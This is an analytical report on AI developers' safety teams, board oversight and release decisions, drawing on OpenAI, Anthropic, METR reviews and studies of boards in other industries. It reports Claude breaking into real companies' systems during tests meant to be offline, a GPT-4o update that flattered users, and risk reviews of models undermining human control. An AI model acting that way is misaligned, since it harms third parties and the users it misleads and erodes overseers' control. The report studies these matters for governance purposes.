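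Headcount is also a weaker measure of a safety team's capacity than it used to be, because computing power can replace some of the staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of tests, training and other model activity for signs that the company's models had reached the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. A small team with plenty of computing power might therefore find more than a large team without it.

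Expertise is even harder to measure. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote about his reasons in The Atlantic. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, agreed that the methods of professional safety engineering had not become established. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

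Robinson's complaint is plausible, and people from those fields would probably improve how AI developers plan for human error. But NASA lost *Columbia* despite having more of that experience than almost any other organisation.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. On paper, the team was strong in three of the four properties: expert members, a large budget and a leader on the board.

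About six people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to the computing power it was promised (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but its leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas.

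OpenAI had also left the promise vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the company could have kept its promise by giving safety research 5% of the 2023 amount each year, a share that would have fallen to about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

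Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. He also said he had disagreed for some time with the leadership about the company's priorities, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

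Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. They thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and he never returned to work after Altman came back. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If the majority are right, the team's resources depended on one person's relationship with the chief executive, and having 25 experts did not make up for the loss of that relationship.

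These accounts are good evidence that a company can give too few resources to a safety team it has praised in public. They are much weaker evidence about whether warnings reach the top, because the Superalignment team worked on systems that did not exist yet, and none of the accounts describes it finding a danger in a product and failing to get the news to the board.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

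OpenAI's Preparedness team was more directly involved in releases, because it measured whether new models had dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, according to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

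An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Engadget apologised for repeating it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro, hired early that year, was no longer head of preparedness.

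Both sides describe specialists who are each responsible for one kind of danger, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Neither side describes a loss of expertise, and Constantin found no sign that anybody had lost a job. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the specialists' findings, also stayed in place.

The important change is that OpenAI lost an executive who worked only on catastrophic risk. This could make warnings either more or less likely to reach the top. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, places the Preparedness team inside the larger Safety Systems department. If Scandinaro reported to the head of that department, removing his post left one fewer manager for warnings to pass through. But Jain, who has many other duties, is now the lowest-ranking person responsible for noticing that a model's skill at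 hacking and its skill at improving other AI systems might be more dangerous in combination than separately.

Jain was also new to the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI put research and safety under one vice president, Mia Glaese, and made Jain interim head. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left around that time. Even if they all left for ordinary reasons, an engineer with a concern that summer might not have known whom to tell.

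### Separate teams or embedded staff

One argument for a separate safety team is that people whose pay and promotion don't depend on a product's launch can say that it isn't ready. Another is that a team covering the whole company can notice when two minor problems combine. The *Columbia* accident supports both arguments. The safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for money, and each group of engineers and managers knew a different part of what had happened.

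The case for embedding safety staff among the people who build the models is that they learn of problems sooner and can fix them more easily. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when any objection means a delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument when Leike left, saying they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between safety and capabilities, and more testing of models under development.

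*Columbia* also supports this side. The people who recognised the danger were working engineers, while the safety representatives knew too little about the analysis to challenge it. Superalignment shows another weakness of separate teams. When a safety group has its own budget line, executives can cut it without affecting a product.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk. Safety staff inside a product team would face much the same pressures, although ethics is a broader subject than catastrophic danger and the interviews can't show how often warnings failed.

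The two arguments mostly concern different stages of the work. Embedding safety staff with developers helps them find problems because they work closely with the model, but judging whether a problem should stop a release requires some independence from the launch. A company can have both if safety staff work beside the developers but someone outside the development team sets their pay and hears their objections, which is roughly the arrangement NASA reached after 2006. OpenAI's merger of research and safety brings safety staff closer to the models, but it also makes one executive responsible for both advancing the research and questioning it.

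### A safety team built like the Federal Reserve

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed a stronger form of separation in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), which compares safety teams with American agencies that Congress has shielded from the president. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. The bank also funds itself with interest on its investments. A president who wants lower interest rates before an election therefore has few ways to force the bank to cut them.

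OpenAI's safety bodies had none of these protections. The chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could remove them at will. If the Preparedness team found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo suggested that the board ratify appointments to the safety bodies, that members be protected against dismissal, that a separate fund pay for their work, and that the bodies report directly to the board. This is close to what the *Columbia* investigators recommended to NASA, and it addresses the same weakness, which is that safety officers may hold back unpopular warnings if their budget is not secure.

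He admitted that safety staff with secure jobs could slow decisions that should be quick, and that money spent on them would not go towards useful products. He also noted that American courts had been turning against independent agencies, partly for similar reasons.

A company can usually rewrite its own policies, whereas Congress created the Federal Reserve by law, and people frustrated by the bank's decisions can't reorganise it. The protections would therefore need to be in contracts or in an agreement with a regulator, like the one that protects the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Ratification by the board would also add little independence at OpenAI while most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board as well.

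Long terms would also suit AI developers badly. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Even a three-year fixed term would be a significant change, because it would outlast most of the reorganisations.

### METR's check on Anthropic's safety staff

A company can also ask outsiders to check its safety team's conclusions, as Anthropic has done with METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of advanced AI. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would undermine human control and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by two of their colleagues and another by METR.

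By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating to "low". METR agreed in October, but for different reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that it couldn't rule out models having harmful aims of their own, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

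The reasons the risk is low matter more than the conclusion that it is low. Good safeguards may keep it low as models improve, but if it is low because current models are weak, the next model could raise it, and the same internal methods might miss the change. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive the company's Risk Reports, so a report that sounds too confident could mislead them even when its conclusion is right.

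For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not look for evidence missing from it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or censored their review, though it removed nothing. For a second review, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and let it disclose whether the company had removed anything.

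With that access, METR again found the overall risk low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on this danger didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the text.

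Preparing files for outside reviewers can uncover problems before the reviewers read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 records, in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. In August, Anthropic staff gathering files for METR came across records the search had missed, which showed a fourth break-in that had happened in January. This led Anthropic to widen the search to 481 million records, which turned up no others as serious.

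But outside reviews are slow. METR published its finding about the warning threshold on 5 November, and it covered models that Anthropic had by 15 July. Anthropic may have heard the conclusion privately before then, but a director who relied on the published review would have learned of a possible warning almost four months late.

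## What studies of other boards, panels and firms have found

There are too few AI developers, and they publish too little about their decisions, for anyone to test statistically whether the membership of their boards affects those decisions. Researchers have run such tests on medical companies, courts, banks and other large firms. The results are mixed, but studies of decisions about safety or individual rights have generally found clearer effects than studies of profit.

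### How selection effects mislead

Suppose that 100 companies are cautious and 100 are bold. When tests of a new product look worrying, the cautious companies delay it 50% of the time and the bold ones 10%, regardless of who sits on their boards. If 60 of the cautious companies and 20 of the bold ones have a safety expert on the board, companies with an expert will delay (60 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1)/80 = 40% of worrying products, and companies without one will delay about 23%. A researcher who compared only these two figures would wrongly attribute the difference of 17 percentage points to the experts.

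The real effect of a member is the difference between two versions of the same decision. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, write it as

Δ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

where *Y*(1) is the decision with the member present and *Y*(0) is the decision without her. Nobody can observe both, because a board decides each question only once. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that shows what would probably have happened otherwise.

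Lotteries, like the one used for India's village councils, provide the best evidence on whether a board's composition affects its decisions, and legal quotas provide the next best. When a law makes every company change its board, a company's own attitudes can't explain why it changed. But a quota reaches all companies at about the same time, so a recession in the same years can look like an effect of the law. A quota may also change several things about a board at once. If the new directors are younger as well as female, for example, it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

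Many studies can't use a lottery or a law, so they compare each company before and after its board changed. This controls for anything about the company that stays the same, such as the kind of product it sells or a long-standing culture of caution, but not for something that changes along with the board, such as a new chief executive who both recruits different directors and tightens safety procedures.

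### Medical companies and dangerous products

Recalling a medical product is probably the closest well-studied equivalent of holding back an AI model. The company has evidence that its product could hurt people, acting on it is expensive and embarrassing, and managers have some choice about when to act.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) analysed 4,271 recalls of products, including drugs and medical devices, by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the researchers counted the days between a company learning of a defect and starting the recall. Women held 14% of board seats on average, ranging from none to 45%.

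The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies recalls by how dangerous the defect is. A class I defect has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, while a class III defect, such as a misprinted label, is unlikely to hurt anyone. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reported that companies that went from no women on the board to at least one started class I recalls 28 days (35%) sooner. The same companies made 120% more class III recalls, or 12 additional ones.

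The extra minor recalls may reflect less concealment of defects, and don't seem to mean that these companies made worse products. *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to industry executives, companies can choose not to recall a product with a minor defect because the defect is easy to hide from regulators. Some of the extra recalls may still be wasteful. David Ketchen, one of the researchers, told Citeline that recalling a whole batch over a missing leaflet wouldn't necessarily make sense when the same directions are printed on the box. A more careful AI developer might likewise catch dangerous models sooner but also spend weeks on trivial faults.

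Estimates by Wowak and colleagues imply that firms with one woman on the board made serious recalls about 23% faster than firms with none. The figures are 45% for two women and 62% for three or more. The estimate for one woman was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Wowak and colleagues concluded that a board may need at least two women before serious recalls speed up. But the estimates look more like a steady rise than a threshold.

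The design is fairly good but falls short of an experiment. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which rules out the simplest selection effect, that careful companies had always had more women directors. They also controlled for changes in sales, research spending and past recalls, and tested whether recalls were changing the boards instead of the other way round. These checks don't fully rule out the possibility that a company responded to a scandal by bringing in new directors and new quality managers in the same year.

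It is also unclear how the directors affected recalls. Post and colleagues admit that they can't tell from their records why recalls changed. Ketchen said it would be very rare for a board to order a recall, and that boards instead "set a tone" for the managers who do. One way they can do this is through pay. The researchers heard of a manufacturing manager whose board had approved a bonus of up to $30,000 a year, about a quarter of his pay, for announcing no recalls of his product line. If boards mostly work this way, a safety-focused director at an AI developer might achieve more by changing what executives earn bonuses for than by voting on a particular model.

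The study examined women directors, not safety experts. Kaitlin Wowak pointed out that women directors more often come from outside business, for example from philanthropy, so an outsider's perspective may have mattered more than gender. A medical company that delays a recall must also answer to the FDA, which can make a director's warning more persuasive, whereas no American regulator has comparable authority over AI models in general.

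### Appeals judges with a woman on the panel

US federal courts of appeals normally hear cases in panels of three judges. The courts rotate judges through the panels instead of letting them choose their colleagues, which makes it much easier to separate the effect of a panel's members from the effect of whatever brought them together.

Boyd and colleagues tested whether male judges vote differently when a woman sits on their panel. They examined decisions up to 2002 in 13 areas of law, from abortion to environmental protection. In cases about sex discrimination at work, men were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination if the panel included a woman. The estimates imply that men did so about 30% of the time on all-male panels and about 43% of the time on mixed ones. They found no reliable effect in the other 12 areas.

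A single result could be luck. If the 13 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). But the estimate for sex discrimination was about four times its standard error, which would rarely happen by luck, and earlier studies had found the same effect. The lack of an effect is less certain in some of the other areas. The environmental cases, for example, included only 147 votes by men, compared with 1,075 in the sex discrimination cases.

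The pattern also helps to explain why the men changed their votes. Boyd and colleagues set out four theories of how women might matter on a court:

- **Different voice:** women see the world differently, so they should vote differently from men on most subjects.
- **Representation:** women act for other women, so they should vote differently on issues such as abortion and sexual harassment.
- **Information:** women know things from their own careers that male colleagues find credible, so they should influence men's votes, but only where that knowledge is relevant.
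- **Organisation:** judges have the same training and face the same constraints, so gender should make no difference.

Only the information theory predicts that men will change their votes, mainly in cases about discrimination at work. Those cases were also the only area in which women voted differently from men, by about 10 percentage points. If the theory also holds for AI developers, a safety researcher on the board would influence her colleagues' views on whether a test for deception is reliable, but would not make them more cautious in general.

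A man might instead vote with a female colleague out of politeness or to avoid a dissent. Boyd and colleagues could not test this properly, or say whether a second woman would have had any further effect, because too few panels had two women and one man.

The wheel doesn't assign judges completely at random either, because courts in different regions have different judges and older judges can take fewer cases. The researchers estimated how likely each vote was to come from a mixed panel, given the judge's politics, experience and similar facts. They then compared votes on mixed panels with votes on all-male panels that had been about equally likely to include a woman. In disability and death penalty cases, a simple comparison had suggested that a woman's presence changed men's votes, but the effect disappeared in this matched comparison.

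This is good evidence that one member can change how others vote without a critical mass. But a judge has one of three votes on a panel, while a director may have one of seven or more on a board. Appeals judges also have jobs for life, equal votes and the same written record of the case. A director at an AI developer may owe her seat to the chief executive's allies, and she depends on executives for much of her information.

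### Banks that gave risk officers more power

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested whether banks had controlled their risks. Many banks had appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who watches for dangers across the whole bank, much as a head of preparedness is supposed to at an AI developer.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee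 had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

The study's main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. The larger figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, and would reduce the average tail risk from 4.7% to about 4.1%. This is a modest improvement, but it could be worth a lot of money to a large bank.

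Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during it. The evidence that they held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis is weaker, because the difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli considered selection effects. A bank with a cautious culture might both avoid risk and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer would appear to reduce risk even if the culture was the cause. A risky bank might also appoint a powerful risk officer because it needs one, which would hide the officer's effect.

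The study looked at banks that had done badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis to test whether banks mostly chose their risk management to fit their risks. If so, those that suffered most should have strengthened it most. They didn't, and their risk management stayed weaker than other banks' for years. This suggests that a lasting culture shaped both how much risk a bank took and how much power it gave its risk officers.

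Ellul and Yerramilli then tried to isolate the effect of risk management itself. For each bank, they measured how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Pressure to keep up with these peers could make a bank improve its own risk management, but shouldn't otherwise affect its losses years later. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower risk. This is some evidence that risk management reduces risk, but banks of similar size often do similar business, so the peers' choices might reflect something else they shared. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that culture and risk management both mattered and were very difficult to separate.

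Having a chief risk officer was not enough. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, and all did by 2008, when many were in serious trouble. But over the whole period the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. *Corporate governance and risk*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, similarly found that having a risk committee on the board made no significant difference to how much risk a company took. This suggests looking less at whether an AI developer has a head of safety or a safety committee, and more at the head's rank and pay and how often the committee meets.

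### Financial experts who favoured risk

After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators blamed bank directors who didn't understand what their banks were buying. The obvious remedy was to appoint more directors who understood those investments.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks did slightly better than others while times were good and much worse during the crisis, so the directors' expertise might have made things worse.

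An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), counts a director as a financial expert if they work at a financial institution, have a finance job elsewhere, teach a subject such as finance or economics, or invest professionally. By this definition, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the banks had none. Among large banks, those with more experts held less capital to absorb losses. But experts did not seem to lead banks into property lending, one of the main causes of the crisis.

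Minton and colleagues considered and rejected the explanation that reckless chief executives picked experts who would approve anything. They had more trouble ruling out a bank's general appetite for risk, which might have led it both to appoint financial experts and to take more risk. Boards changed too little over the period for them to compare each bank with itself over time, so they warned readers to be careful about drawing causal conclusions. Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, found a similar pattern in British banks, where experts were associated with better performance but also with higher risk, especially at large banks. The similar result makes a coincidence less likely, but a shared selection effect could still explain both findings.

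### Why expertise and caution can part

Minton and colleagues suggest a reason why experts might favour risk. Governments insure bank deposits and often rescue large banks, so shareholders don't bear the whole cost of a disaster. Suppose that a bank's shareholders have $50 million at stake, and the bank can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $150 million. On average the bet loses money:

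0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −$6 million

But the shareholders can't lose more than their $50 million, so for them it is worth taking:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +$4 million

Somebody else, such as the deposit insurer, covers the remaining losses. A director who doesn't understand the bet may turn it down out of nervousness, while a financial expert who works for the shareholders can see that it is profitable for them.

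A company that releases a dangerous AI model can lose no more than everything it has, but the public could lose far more in a catastrophe. Directors who understood the model perfectly but cared only about the company might therefore release it.

A director's expertise affects how well she estimates a danger, while her caution affects how much weight she gives it. Suppose a director supports a release if its benefit is greater than *w* × *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is its size, and *w* is the weight she puts on harm compared with benefit. The table shows how four directors would decide if the benefit is 10, *H* is 1,000 and the true value of *p* is 0.5%.

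| Director | Estimate of *p* | *w* | Weighted harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, ordinary caution | 0.5% | 1 | 5 | Release |
| Expert, high caution | 0.5% | 3 | 15 | Delay |
| Non-expert who overestimates the danger | 2% | 1 | 20 | Delay |
| Non-expert who underestimates it | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | Release |

The cautious non-expert in the last row releases the model because she doesn't see the problem, while the ordinary expert sees it and releases the model anyway because she thinks it is worth the risk. Both experts would delay if the true chance of harm were 2%, so expertise makes a board more cautious only when its other members underestimate the danger.

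The two studies of American banks fit this distinction reasonably well. Ellul and Yerramilli studied people whose job was to limit risk, and found that banks took less risk when those people had more power. Minton and colleagues found more risk at banks with more directors who understood risk but had no particular duty to reduce it. The distinction doesn't separate the studies perfectly, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index also counts finance experience on the risk committee as a strength. But Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more finance experience among all their independent directors tended to have weaker risk management, perhaps because those banks thought their directors could do the job instead.

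Whether adding a distinguished machine learning researcher makes an AI developer's board more careful depends on what the researcher wants and whether she has a duty to prevent harm.

### Women on boards and company profits

Far more studies have looked at profit than at safety. *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (Post and Byron, 2015) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 140 of the profit studies. Those studies covered about 90,000 firms in 35 countries, according to Lehigh University's *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*.

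Companies with more women directors had somewhat higher accounting returns (profits relative to the money invested in the business), but researchers found no direct link with stock market performance, Carrier Management (2014) reported. Companies with more women on the board tended to perform better in countries where men and women were more equal, and worse in countries where they were less equal.

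Another meta-analysis, *Does Gender Matter?* by Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues (2015), found no relationship between women's presence on boards and financial performance unless other factors were involved. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, concluded from this research that the relationship is either very weak or absent, which seems a fair reading. A meta-analysis also can't correct flaws in the studies it combines. If successful companies find it easier to recruit women, for example, combining 140 studies that ignore this makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

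Weak effects on profit don't show that board members have no influence, because profit also depends on prices, rivals, interest rates and thousands of decisions that never reach the board. Directors may also change how a board works without making the company richer. Kris Byron told the Academy of Management that boards with more women monitored managers more closely and took more part in strategy, but that the effect on profits was neither wholly good nor wholly bad.

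*Women on Boards of Directors and Corporate Social Performance* (Byron and Post, 2016), a later meta-analysis of 87 samples, is more relevant to safety. It found a generally positive link between women directors and socially responsible business practices. Selection could easily contribute to this link too, because a company that cares about its social reputation has an obvious reason to appoint more women.

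### The dispute over Norway's quota

In 2003, Norway passed a law requiring women to hold 40% of board seats at certain companies, up from 9% at the time. The companies had not chosen this change, so economists could use it to study what happens when outsiders decide who sits on a board.

In *The Changing of the Boards*, Ahern and Dittmar (2012) compared companies that already had women directors with companies that had to replace more of their board to meet the quota for women directors. They found that the quota caused share prices to drop when the government announced it. A large decline in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, followed. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed the loss to the new directors' youth and lack of senior experience, not to their sex.

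Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited*, objected to the method. It is hard to identify the day investors learned about the quota, because politicians had been discussing it for some time. Share prices also tend to move together, so if 100 companies fall on the same day, a single piece of bad news may be the cause. A method that treats those falls as 100 separate pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. The companies that had to change most also differed from the others in ways that may have made them more vulnerable to the financial crisis.

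In *Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?*, Eckbo and colleagues corrected for such problems and could not reject the possibility that the quota had no effect on value. They also noted that companies could have escaped the quota fairly easily by changing their legal form, but that the quota did not cause them to do so. They took this as a sign that there were plenty of qualified women to appoint.

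The critics probably have the stronger case, since their objections apply to the method whatever the true effect was. But a result consistent with no effect doesn't prove there was none, and share prices are weak evidence of whether the new directors made different decisions.

A quota for safety experts on AI developers' boards might bring in the inexperienced directors that Ahern and Dittmar worried about, even if Norway's quota for women did not. Norway had many experienced women whom companies had overlooked. Far fewer people understand advanced AI, have worked on its dangers and know how to oversee a large company, and many of them already work for one of the developers.

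### Workers on German boards

A change in German law provides an unusually clean test of what happens when a group with its own interests gets a third of a board's seats. German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints the executives and can dismiss them. Some of these corporations had to give workers' representatives a third of the board's seats. A reform abolished this rule for companies incorporated after August 1994 but kept it for those formed earlier.

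Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies formed shortly before and shortly after the cut-off. A company formed in July 1994 should be much like one formed that September, except for who sits on its board. As a check, they also looked at limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. If *W* stands for average wages, the effect of the workers' seats is then

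(*W* older corporations − *W* newer corporations) − (*W* older limited companies − *W* newer limited companies)

The second bracket removes any difference that comes only from a company's age.

The working paper found that having workers on the board had no effect on wages, even at companies that could set wages flexibly, or on the workers' share of the company's income. But companies with workers on the board had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery, according to a summary of the paper.

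This result weakens the case that seats lead to influence. The representatives had a clear constituency, a third of the votes and an obvious interest in higher pay, but pay stayed the same. One likely reason is that shareholders' representatives held the other two-thirds and could outvote them. Writing for the Cato Institute, Jäger and colleagues concluded that the seats did not seem to give workers more bargaining power over wages. By contrast, the women who changed spending in India's village councils held the top post rather than a minority of the seats.

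But the extra investment suggests that the workers' seats did have an effect, though not the one most people would have predicted. Safety-focused directors could likewise lead a company to spend more on security or testing without delaying any model, and a researcher who counted only delayed releases would miss that.

### Comparing the evidence

The table lists the main studies, starting with those most relevant to an AI release. None covers directors chosen for their commitment to safety, so even the most relevant results are analogies. "Closeness" is a judgement of how much the decision studied resembles holding back a risky model, not of the study's quality.

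| Study | Design | Outcome | Size of effect | Closeness to an AI release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wowak and colleagues | Each company before and after its board changed | Speed and number of medical recalls | With at least one woman, serious recalls 28 days sooner and 120% more minor recalls | High: a costly decision about a dangerous product, though one already on sale |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Each bank over time, plus changes at similar banks | Share price falls on a bank's worst days | 5.4% to 13.2% smaller for each standard deviation of stronger risk management | Medium: staff with a duty to restrain profitable risks |
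| Minton and colleagues | Comparison between banks | Risk before the crisis and performance during it | More risk and worse performance with more financial experts | Medium: experts judging complex risks that outsiders partly bear |
| Boyd and colleagues | Nearly random panels of judges | Men's votes in 13 areas of law | 12 to 14 percentage points in sex discrimination cases, no reliable effect elsewhere | Medium: persuasion in a small group, but with no profit at stake |
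| Jäger and colleagues | Companies formed just before and after a legal cut-off | Wages and investment | None on wages, 40% to 50% more long-term capital | Low: a minority with a third of the seats, but a very different decision |
| Post and Byron | Summary of 140 studies | Financial performance | Slightly higher accounting returns, no direct link with stock market performance | Low |
| Ahern and Dittmar | Norway's legal quota | Company value | A large decline | Low |
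| Eckbo and colleagues | The same quota, with different statistical methods | Company value | Not distinguishable from zero | Low |

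## Release decisions at AI developers, traced case by case

The direct evidence of how AI developers' boards behave comes from a handful of releases that insiders, reporters or the companies themselves have described. Drug recalls and bank losses can only suggest what such a board would do. Finding out what changed about a release is usually easier than finding out who changed it, because companies don't publish minutes of the meetings where they decide.

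### ChatGPT, which surprised a director

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman disagreed with her recollection. He said that the company had expected little interest, and that developers had been able to use the underlying model for months.

If Toner is right that the board had not heard of ChatGPT before its release, its members' views could not have affected the decision to release it. At least two members, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to AI safety, but it is unclear whether they would have objected had they known, since few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become.

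### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, before the release, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery at this stage of a release, so the testers had only an impression to set against these results. OpenAI released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

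OpenAI did not name the person who made that call. It is also not known whether the SSC looked at the update, although the subject was within its remit. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), SSC chair Zico Kolter said the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns". According to the article, the committee could, for example, stop a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

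OpenAI then said it would formally approve each new model's behaviour before launch. Deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if it could not be measured precisely. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to feedback from people who simply talk to the model, and let some users try new models early.

The testers had been right and had lost the argument. Complaints from the public then reversed the decision within days.

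### Two delays to an open-weight model

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it after release. In March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would publish one within months. In June he postponed the release until later in the summer, saying the researchers had done something unexpected. On 11 July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August.

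This is one of the few cases where the planned date is public, so outsiders can estimate that the second delay lasted about three weeks, but they don't know who asked for it.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version still did not reach the High level. The extra weeks may therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the model without changing it.

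Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the work, said OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which includes performance. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2. OpenAI probably couldn't have reacted that quickly unless it knew about the release beforehand, but it had a commercial reason to avoid an embarrassing comparison.

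### Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

As far as is publicly known, neither xAI nor Meta had an AI safety researcher on its board in 2025. xAI went ahead with a disputed release, while Meta delayed a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

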